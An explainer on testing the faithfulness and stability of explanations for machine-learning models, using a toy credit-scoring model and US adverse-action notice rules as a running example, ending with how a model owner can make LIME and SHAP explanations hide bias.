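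*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original model had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

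Many explanation methods also work by removing features, so the same distortion can affect both the explanation and the test. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) traces part of this distortion to poor calibration. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. The paper shows mathematically that poor calibration can bias explanations built from altered inputs. A companion paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), proposes ReCalX, which makes the model's outputs more reliable for the alterations that an explanation method uses.

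Other remedies make the altered inputs more realistic. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the removed parts of an image with content from an image generator. This distinguished real explanation methods from random pixel removal more clearly than older ways of filling gaps. But for vision transformers, a newer type of image model, blurring the removed parts or filling them with the average colour gave similar results.

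In tabular data, the evaluator can replace a feature's value with others that fit the applicant's remaining features. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compares two ways of altering inputs, one of which preserves the correlations between features. It checks whether the altered inputs are realistic by measuring their distance from their ten nearest neighbours in the training data. A lender could use the same check to discard altered applicants who don't resemble anyone in its records.

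Realistic replacements can make a feature look unimportant when the model relies on it. Suppose a model uses debt and ignores missed payments. The evaluator would replace the debt of an applicant who has missed payments with a value drawn from other applicants with missed payments, nearly all of whom have high debt. The score would hardly change, so debt would seem not to matter. The evaluator has to choose between testing the model on unrealistic applicants and testing it on applicants who have barely changed.

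### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues avoid the unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), compares explanation methods across a whole dataset. The evaluator uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. A new model then learns from the altered training images. If its accuracy on the altered test images falls sharply, the method has found pixels that carry information about the answer. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting because two models trained on the same data can differ slightly.

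They applied the test to 18 ways of ranking pixels, on three collections of photographs. As controls they used random rankings and a simple edge-finding filter, neither of which depends on the model. Three popular methods did worse than random rankings at every level of removal, including the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy versions of an explanation, did far better than random.

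The drawback is that retraining produces a different model from the one being examined. If the lender deleted debt from all its records and retrained, the new model could use missed payments instead and be almost as accurate. An evaluator might then wrongly conclude that debt had been unimportant to the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop once all the features that carry the same information are gone. The test also requires a lot of computing, and it cannot show whether the explanation in one applicant's letter is faithful.

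In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) later found a more basic weakness. They blurred existing heat maps, which show each pixel's attribution, without using the model or the image. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but it improved the retraining score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one type of blur and in 76 of 81 with another. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant of the test designed to reduce distortions.

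The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. A retrained model was still 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern depends on how the model works. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove more scattered pixels.

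### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes a particular model, it should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) test this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a neural network's learned weights with random numbers. They start with the layer nearest the output and work back towards the input, producing a new heat map at each stage and measuring how similar it is to the original. In a second test, they shuffle the training labels, train a new model until it has memorised the wrong answers, and compare its heat maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

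The gradient method passed these tests, but guided backpropagation, which traces an output back to the pixels while discarding negative signals, failed. Its heat maps looked much the same after the randomisation had destroyed everything the network had learned, and they resembled the output of an edge detector. People find such maps convincing because they outline the object in the picture.

The equivalent for the lender is a letter template that gives a short credit history as the reason whatever the model does. Randomising the model's weights would leave the letter unchanged, which would show that it doesn't depend on the model. But passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a program that picked a reason at random would give a different reason each time and also pass.

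Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove a version of this point for a common measure of image similarity, on which heat maps of pure noise score close to the best possible result. They also show that a faithful explanation should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. Randomising the later layers of a network leaves its early layers intact. If those early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass has no effect on the network's output, and a faithful heat map should leave it blank before and after randomisation. In some networks, connections that skip layers carry so much of the signal that the outputs stay similar after a layer is randomised.

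This helps to explain why guided backpropagation does badly when the evaluator randomises the weights, yet clearly beats the gradient method when the evaluator covers parts of the image and watches the output. The result of the randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) adds that randomising the weights is not guaranteed to change a model enough to change a correct explanation, so an evaluator may wrongly reject the explanation when the model still works.

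Evaluators can reduce some of these problems. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of measures for explanations, describes versions of the test that average over slightly noisy copies of the input to make the comparison more stable. It also helps to check how much the outputs changed before expecting the explanations to change. Even then, the test is best used to reject methods whose explanations don't depend on the model, as Adebayo and colleagues intended. Binder and colleagues advise against using it to rank the remaining methods.

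### Building cases where the answer is known

Researchers can write a model as a set of rules, which makes it as easy to check as the toy model, but this suits only explanation methods that do not require access to a trained network's internals. They can instead train an ordinary model on artificial data that they control.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained models on artificial images, time series and tables. They define a component's true importance as how much the model's output falls when only that component is removed. For the image test, they made black-and-white silhouettes from FunnyBirds, an existing set of computer-generated birds with six parts, including a beak, wings and a tail. The FunnyBirds training data already included birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input. For the time series, they followed each silhouette's outline and recorded its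 distance from the centre. For the tables, they used three numerical features and a known formula for the label, and measured the effect of lowering each feature by one small step.

They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every type of data. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, while RISE hides random parts of the input and averages the results. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients compare the input with a blank one. The table shows the best and worst results on their main measure, which is the overlap between the explanation and the true importance. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

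| Data | Best overlap | Worst overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.380 (DeepLIFT and integrated gradients) | 0.293 (LIME) |
| Time series | 0.522 (RISE) | 0.007 (Kernel SHAP) |
| Tables | 0.980 (gradient) | 0.560 (LIME) |

No method did well on everything. On images, the best average was 0.380, with a standard deviation of 0.43, which suggests that the explanations were close to the truth for some birds and far from it for others. The ranking also depended on the measure. LIME came last on overlap but first on how well it separated relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, scoring 0.932 where chance is 0.5. It worked on segments that already divided the bird from the background, so it found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

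The gradient method's near-perfect result on tables needs careful interpretation because the method and the test measure almost the same quantity. The method estimates the effect of a tiny change, and the test defines the truth as the effect of a small step. Kernel SHAP instead compares each feature's actual value with 0, so its overlap of 0.601 is poor evidence that it would mislead a lender who wanted to know why an applicant differs from one with no problems.

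The result of such a test depends heavily on how it defines true importance. Under the image test's definition, removing one problem at a time from the toy model's applicant who scores 0.9 gives true importances of 0, 0 and 0.1. If both lists were scaled to add up to 1, the Shapley attribution would overlap with these by only 0.125, yet it better reflects what happens when debt and missed payments are both removed. Synthetic data removes the doubt about unrealistic inputs, but the researcher still has to decide which changes count as the truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also caution that synthetic data may lack the complexity of real cases, and see such tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

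### How reliable the measures are

Researchers have also tested the measures themselves, with discouraging results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures agreed only weakly. A method that came first on one measure often came last on another, and some measures depended heavily on settings that their inventors had not documented. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four such studies of different measures, all of which found many of the measures unreliable or unstable from one experiment to the next.

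Weak agreement between measures can have two causes. One is that a measure is a noisy or distorted estimate of what it is meant to capture, as when a grey patch disrupts an image model's predictions. Better replacements and more repetitions can help with this. The other is that the measures capture different things. The toy model has no noise and every input is valid, yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency still rank debt and short history in opposite orders. Averaging the two would hide this disagreement, and more data would not resolve it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict.

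Before relying on a measure, a lender can test it on explanations known to be good or bad. Some researchers count how often a measure scores a faithful explanation higher than a random one. The lender could write a simple model, derive a correct explanation from its formula, and add a false one of the same length, such as the template letter. For the toy model, if each letter may give only one reason, comprehensiveness fails this check because it scores "short history" higher than "high debt". If each letter may give two reasons, it ranks debt and missed payments first by a wide margin. Comprehensiveness is therefore unsafe for letters with a single reason whenever two problems can substitute for each other.

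## Choosing a test when the tests disagree: the case of credit denial notices

Because measures of faithfulness can disagree, a lender has to justify its choice of measure as well as report the result. In a paper from November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to do this by breaking a faithfulness test into parts that an evaluator can defend separately. They apply the approach to the notices that US lenders send to people they refuse credit.

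### The three parts of a faithfulness test

A test must specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The table covers seven of the eight measures. The analysis applies to rationales and feature attributions for a fixed model, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model.

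| Measure | Altered inputs | Response that counts in the explanation's favour | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs changed by amounts the evaluator chooses | The score changes by as much as the attribution predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with a random set of features replaced, always the same number | The score falls further when the replaced features have larger attributions | Correlation |
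| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | Single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | Inputs with the top-ranked feature altered, then the top two, and so on | The score falls | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Inputs with noise added to the top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | Single comparison |
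| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Inputs with noise added to all the other features | The score stays the same | Average |

Small differences in any part of a test can matter. Comprehensiveness and AOPC both measure a fall in the score, but only AOPC depends on the order in which an explanation ranks its features. PGI ignores the direction of the change. If large savings lower an applicant's denial score, altering the savings figure raises the score. An explanation that ranks savings highly then does better on PGI but worse on a measure that rewards a fall. The way a test combines its results also matters, since doubling every number in an accurate attribution would make its infidelity worse but leave its faithfulness correlation unchanged.

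In the toy credit model, the same attribution can get the worst or the best possible faithfulness correlation, depending on how many features the evaluator removes at a time. For the applicant who scores 0.9, the Shapley attribution is 0.35 for high debt, 0.35 for missed payments and 0.10 for a short history. If the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the score falls by 0.1 for short history and does not change for the other two, so the correlation is −1. If the evaluator removes two at a time, the score falls by 0.7 for debt with missed payments and by 0.1 for each of the other two pairs. The attributions for these pairs add up to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.45, so the correlation is +1.

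### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements and argue for the third. The measures might rest on competing concepts of faithfulness. They might measure the same quantity with some error, like thermometers that differ by a degree. Or they might share one incomplete concept of faithfulness and differ in how they fill in the missing details.

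An evaluator has to decide what an explanation claims before judging whether it is accurate, because the explanation alone does not settle this. For the applicant who scores 0.9, a rationale that names high debt is accurate if it means that the debt was enough for a refusal, but not if it means that the refusal depended on the debt. Attributions are just as ambiguous, because a reader can treat the numbers as predictions of how the score would change, as a ranking of the features, or only as a way to pick out the top few.

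The paper also draws support from the rewritten measures. All eight evaluate an explanation using the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, which suggests that they share a standard of accuracy rather than relying on competing concepts. Each rewritten version also matches its original exactly, which suggests that the measures define different quantities rather than imperfectly estimating the same one.

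The central argument succeeds, but the supporting ones are weaker. The shared standard results partly from the framework, which admits only measures that depend on the model solely through its scores on the inputs being compared. Some researchers might hold that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the features the explanation names. A test based on this competing concept could not have been among the eight. Shanklin and colleagues mention the concept and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied.

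The exact match also doesn't rule out that the tests are noisy measures of the same thing, since an engineer could describe exactly how two thermometers work even though both measure temperature. The toy model is better evidence against this, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagree in it even though it has no noise. The paper leaves open whether some choices, such as what to replace a removed feature with, are part of the claim or a source of measurement error.

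### What US law requires in a denial notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal for US lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and other characteristics, and required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. A lender can't meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach the passing score.

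The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to requiring faithfulness. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason, and must give the real reason even if the applicant cannot see its relevance, as with the age of a car. However, the notice can be very brief. It may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

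The interpretation gives two example methods for selecting reasons. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar". Both example methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard. The toy model combines debt and missed payments into one term, max(D, M), so a lender could not apply either method directly or check whether another method gives similar results.

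The notices have two purposes, which Shanklin and colleagues trace to the law's history. Lenders who have to explain their decisions should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants should be able to see where they fell short and correct any errors. Both purposes require true reasons, but helping applicants also requires reasons they can use.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Forvis Mazars (2025), an accounting firm, lists a later circular on the regulation's sample notices among the 67 documents withdrawn. The circulars explained an existing duty, so the duty remains, but lenders and applicants can no longer cite current guidance that using a complex model does not exempt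 a lender from it.

The other change is the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April. It removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and added restrictions on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in federal court.

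The rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues observe that notices mainly deter this kind of discrimination, so the legal case for faithful reasons still holds after both changes.

### How the Wells Fargo method selects reasons

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select reasons from models whose factors interact, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, divide the gap between the refused applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile:

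1. Choose a reference profile, which is a set of feature values that the model would approve.
2. Combine closely related features, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's values, and record how much each switch changes the score. Do this in every possible order and average the results for each factor.
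4. Name the factors with the largest averages in the notice.

For the toy applicant who scores 0.9, the reference can be an applicant with no problems, who scores 0.1. Write s(D, M, H) for the score. There are six possible orders. Debt comes first in two of them and last in two, and it comes second once after missed payments and once after a short history. Its contribution is therefore:

⅓ [s(1,0,0) − s(0,0,0)] + ⅙ [s(1,1,0) − s(0,1,0)] + ⅙ [s(1,0,1) − s(0,0,1)] + ⅓ [s(1,1,1) − s(0,1,1)]

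= ⅓ (0.7) + ⅙ (0) + ⅙ (0.7) + ⅓ (0) = 0.35

The other contributions also match the Shapley attribution above, so a notice with two reasons would name high debt and missed payments.

Nair and colleagues prefer to divide the log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability, because developers usually fit credit models on that scale. If the toy score were a probability, dividing the log-odds would raise the short history's share of the gap from 12.5% to about 18%. The order of the reasons would stay the same, but it could change in a model whose contributions were closer in size.

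Their main example uses simulated data on 50,000 credit card customers and a neural network with ten features. The model refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. For one applicant, at 85.8%, the two largest contributions come from the number of accounts recently past due (31.3%) and the total amount past due (28.9%), ahead of the length of the credit history (26.5%). A notice with two reasons would describe late payment twice. After the researchers combine the ten features into five factors, late payment accounts for 75.7% and credit history for 30.2%, so the notice would name both. (Other factors slightly favour the applicant, which is why the figures add up to more than 100%.)

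Shanklin and colleagues prove that selecting the largest contributions always produces the notice that scores best, among notices of the same length, on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The variant replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, then correlates the fall in the applicant's score with the share of the notice's reasons in each group. In the toy model, the notice naming debt and missed payments scores 0.71, while the other two pairs each score 0.12. A lender therefore cannot use this measure as an independent check on the method.

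### Which choices the law and the notice's purpose support

The choice of reference has the clearest support. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile that barely qualifies, because the notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and applicants need to know where they fell short of the standard. One of the regulator's examples also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their example sets each feature at its 75th percentile, which gives a default probability of 1.6%, far below the 25% limit.

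The toy model supports the argument. The lender approves only applicants with no problems and applicants whose only problem is a short history, who score 0.2. If the reference is the approved applicant with a short history, the contributions become 0.35, 0.35 and 0. The 0 is for the short history, which is correct because it made no difference to the refusal.

The legal support is weaker, since the regulator's other example compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Nair and colleagues also see difficulties with using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant as the reference. The boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and a reference that differs for each applicant is harder to explain to many customers.

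A lender that chooses references just above the passing score still has to decide which of those applicants to use. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested the effect of this choice on simulated credit records. (Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper.) They compared each refused applicant with 50 random applicants who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 most similar of those who had narrowly passed. Switching groups changed the main reason for refusal for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula for risk changed it for only about 7%.

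One refused applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available credit on revolving accounts such as credit cards. The random references also used 53% on average, so revolving credit contributed −0.07 to a gap of 1.76, while late payment contributed 1.87. The similar references had all paid late but used only 27% of their credit. Compared with these references, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payment 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the contributions changed unusually sharply between the two sets of references, but both sets fit the regulator's description.

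Against the random references, the age of the applicant's credit file made the second-largest contribution, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old. By design, younger files in the simulation were less risky for people who used much of their credit. A lender could lawfully list "length of credit history" on the notice without saying which way it counted, and most applicants would probably conclude that theirs was too short.

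How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. One reason to use Shapley contributions is that they split a joint effect among the factors instead of counting it in full for each. But Regulation B does not define the principal reasons as the factors with the largest shares. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, while late payments and recent credit inquiries act separately.

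| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure were wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

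Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but in the toy model it would wrongly put the short history first, as comprehensiveness does. Since neither rule suits every model, a lender could calculate both rankings and have someone review the cases where they produce different notices. Even the correct toy notice, "high debt, missed payments", does not tell applicants that they have to fix both, and the regulation does not require the lender to say so.

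Combining features into factors prevents a notice from giving the same reason twice and avoids scoring implausible mixtures of values. But the notice has to be specific, and as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a large contribution from "revolving credit" does not show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them. Shanklin and colleagues leave justifying the test's other two parts, the favourable response and the way results combine, to future work.

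### Questions to answer before choosing a measure

An evaluator should answer these questions in writing before seeing any results, so that the results cannot influence the choice of measure:

- What will the reader take the explanation to claim? "You were refused because of your debt" could mean that the debt was enough for a refusal, or that clearing it would lead to approval.
- Is the explanation about the score or the decision? The toy applicant's short history raised the score but made no difference to the refusal.
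- Who or what is the comparison, and why? "Applicants who just passed" is incomplete without a rule for choosing among them.
- Which features will change together, and what values will replace them? The answer should cover problems that can substitute for each other, such as debt and missed payments in the toy model.
- What response from the model would show that the explanation is wrong?
- How will the results combine? An average over all applicants can hide a small group who consistently receive false reasons.
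- Could the explanation method fail this test, or does it select whatever scores best on it?
- Which answers come from the law or the purpose of the explanation, and which are the evaluator's own choice? For the evaluator's own choices, how many notices would change under another reasonable answer?

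## Testing whether explanations are stable and hard to manipulate

An applicant who asks a lender twice why it refused them a loan should get the same answer both times. Evaluators check this by measuring stability, which is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs or repeated runs. Robustness, which is easily confused with stability, is a property of the model's outputs, and a model with robust outputs can still have explanations that change a great deal.

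### Robust outputs with different explanations

The toy credit model's formula is 0.1 + 0.7 × max(D, M) + 0.1 × H, where D is high debt, M is missed payments and H is a short credit history. Two applicants both have high debt and a short credit history, and the second has also missed payments. Both score 0.9, so the score is robust to this difference. But removing the debt lowers the first applicant's score to 0.2 and leaves the second's at 0.9, so a faithful explanation should differ between them. The Shapley attributions for D, M and H are (0.70, 0, 0.10) for the first applicant and (0.35, 0.35, 0.10) for the second.

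Stability alone does not make an explanation good. The letter template that always gives a short credit history as the reason is perfectly stable, but its explanation is false for both applicants. The evaluator looks for changes in an explanation that are not due to a change in the model's behaviour.

Explanations can also change when the lender replaces its model. Suppose the new model ignores debt and uses the formula 0.1 + 0.7 × M + 0.1 × H. Nearly everyone with high debt has also missed payments, so almost all scores stay the same. But the attribution for the applicant with all three problems becomes (0, 0.70, 0.10). In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how common this is on 24 datasets, using SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Among pairs of models that made the same predictions, 35.4% had explanations whose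 feature rankings correlated weakly or not at all (below 0.5). Models of the same type agreed much more closely than models of different types, such as a tree-based model and a linear one.

Thackshanaramana calls this a lottery, but each explanation may be faithful to its own model. A lender that switches to a different type of model should expect some of the reasons in its letters to change even if its decisions do not.

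### Measuring how far two explanations differ

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two explanations rank the features:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Tied features need a slightly different calculation. The table shows invented attributions for a larger credit model with five features, from two runs of the same method on the same applicant.

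| Feature | First run (rank) | Second run (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 0.30 (1) | 0.28 (2) |
| Missed payments | 0.28 (2) | 0.30 (1) |
| Short history | 0.12 (3) | 0.11 (4) |
| Recent inquiries | 0.11 (4) | 0.12 (3) |
| Low savings | 0.02 (5) | 0.02 (5) |

Four features move by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Other measures give very different impressions of the same two runs. The straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers is only 0.03. The two runs share two of their top three features, an overlap of 0.67. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) also defines a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts only features that hold the same position in both lists and is 0 for the top three here.

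The lender should measure overlap among the number of reasons its notices list, because that number affects the result. If a notice lists three reasons, "recent inquiries" would replace "short history" on the second run, but if it lists four, the reasons would be the same both times.

### Repeating the explanation

SHAP can give different results for the same model and applicant. To estimate what the model would do without a feature, it fills in values from other people's records, which it usually draws at random on each run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that confidently refuses an applicant. One run ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranks savings, the current account and credit history highest.

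To find the source of such differences, they vary one random seed at a time. They change the explainer's seed while keeping the trained model to measure variation from the explanation method, and retrain with a new seed to measure variation from the model. The explanation method generally contributed more variation on their two larger datasets, while the model contributed more on the two smaller ones, where training is less certain.

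Researchers ran each explanation five times with samples of 100 records and compared every pair of runs. With one type of neural network, trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. But the straight-line distance between the explanations almost never exceeded the researchers' benchmark for substantial disagreement, so an evaluator who used only distance would have missed the problem.

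Lenders can make explanations repeatable by always using the same seed, but this hides the variation without reducing it. Replacing the random sample with a few representative records did reduce the variation. However, on the same credit data, the resulting attributions were about three to eight times further from a reference that used all the training records than attributions from random samples were. Hwang, Lee and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting the spread of results. This can be slow, since a single run over 9,000 applicants took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

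### Changing the input slightly

Stability tests on similar inputs need realistic alterations, for the same reason that faithfulness tests do. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, make altered copies of a record by moving its values part of the way towards those of a typical record in a nearby group. They discard copies for which the model predicts a different class, then calculate:

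stability of x = average of ρ(e(x), e(x′))

Here e(x) is the explanation of the original record and e(x′) is that of an altered copy. The test uses at least 100 copies, with a suggested threshold of 0.80. A record that passes while similar records mostly fail counts as uncertain, so the user knows to look more closely.

On a dataset about home-equity credit, 62.8% of the records were stable, 9.2% uncertain and 28.0% unstable. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, 98.8% were unstable, although the neural networks classified every mushroom correctly. The researchers attribute this to using the same threshold for every dataset, so the result may reflect the threshold more than the explanations. Still, perfect accuracy does not guarantee a high stability score.

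The test can also penalise a correct explanation. If the evaluator adds missed payments to the first toy applicant's file, the score and the decision stay the same, so the test keeps the altered copy. The rank correlation between the two Shapley attributions is 0, whereas the false template scores 1. Before treating a change in the explanation as a fault, the evaluator should remove debt from both files and run the model. If removing it has different effects, the explanations should differ too.

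Papers use the terms "stability" and "robustness" inconsistently. *Quantifying Explanation Stability and Robustness* (Schäfer, Vanek and Wiese, 2024) uses "stability" for comparisons between similar real cases and "robustness" for comparisons with slightly altered copies. Its robustness score is 1 minus the average distance between explanations, after dividing each distance by the largest in the dataset. A single very large distance can therefore make every other explanation look more robust.

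### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same output and 21 had seen the results conflict. They then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset, perhaps because it had more features to rank.

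In a separate study, the researchers showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose a method because of its underlying theory or how recent it was, or because they considered LIME and SHAP better suited to tabular data. In about a third of the reasons, participants said one explanation better matched their intuition, which rewards plausibility instead of faithfulness. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

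Choosing a favourite method is a poor solution because the methods may be measuring different things. *GRANITE* (2026) describes two main sources of disagreement: how methods treat features that act together and how they treat correlated features. The toy model shows the first, because debt and missed payments act together. For the applicant with all three problems, removing one feature at a time gives an occlusion attribution of (0, 0, 0.10). Its rank correlation with the Shapley attribution is −1, the lowest possible value, even though both calculations are exact.

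*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that each method has its own definition of importance, so when two methods conflict, asking which is correct is usually the wrong question. An evaluator should first check that both methods use the same reference applicant and remove features in the same way. Any remaining disagreement may come from random sampling or from features that act together, and more runs would reduce only the disagreement from sampling.

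*GRANITE* reduces disagreement by dividing the inputs into regions where these effects are weak. In the toy model, Shapley values and occlusion agree exactly for applicants who have not missed payments. A lender could divide applicants in a similar way to find those for whom a single list of numbers is likely to be misleading.

### Whether agreement shows that an explanation is right

Agreement between explanation methods might seem to be evidence that their explanations are true. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) develops this idea from the philosophy of science, where researchers have more confidence in a result if several methods with different weaknesses produce it. The paper argues that an explanation is trustworthy only if different methods with the same goal agree on it. The methods must also give different explanations for cases that differ, which excludes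 the letter template. Each method must also be consistent by itself, so that it explains similar cases similarly and distinct cases differently.

Schuster and Boge accept that all the methods may agree and still be wrong, and they present these conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Their study is conceptual, and they leave the question of how closely agreement tracks correctness to later experiments.

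Agreement is weak evidence when the methods are closely related. Krishna and colleagues found that some pairs of gradient-based methods consistently agreed while others consistently disagreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some methods that look different calculate the same quantity, or nearly so. Agreement between two such methods suggests that the calculation was done properly, but not that the quantity is the right one for the reader's question. Requiring methods to share a goal makes this problem worse, because fewer independent methods remain as the evaluator defines the goal more precisely.

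Explanation methods that calculate different quantities can still share a flaw. LIME and Kernel SHAP both query the model with artificial inputs, so both can give misleading explanations if the model behaves strangely on those inputs. Developers can also control how much explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models to increase that agreement.

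Despite these objections, agreement between methods can still be a practical sign, though not proof, that an explanation is not a by-product of one technique. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement this way when it compares LIME with two versions of SHAP, one that uses the structure of a tree-based model directly and one that relies on sampling. This is reasonable for errors that affect only one method, such as an unlucky sample. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) likewise treats strong disagreement as a reason for further checks and warns that methods that agree closely can all be wrong.

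### How a model's owner can hide bias

The tests so far assume that the lender wants accurate explanations, but a lender that discriminates has a reason to want innocent-looking ones. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a biased model can produce LIME and SHAP explanations that appear unbiased. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that such a model exploits the unrealistic inputs these methods create. It discriminates against real applicants but not against artificial ones, so LIME and SHAP mostly describe behaviour that no applicant encounters, and both can give the same false explanation.

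Later research found that an owner can manipulate explanations by changing how data is coded, without a specially built model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary coding choices, such as grouping ages into brackets. For one person in a census dataset, grouping ages moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model stayed the same. In another test, merging two racial categories reduced the apparent importance of race almost to zero. Analysts make such choices for legitimate reasons, so an auditor cannot treat the choices themselves as evidence of bad intent.

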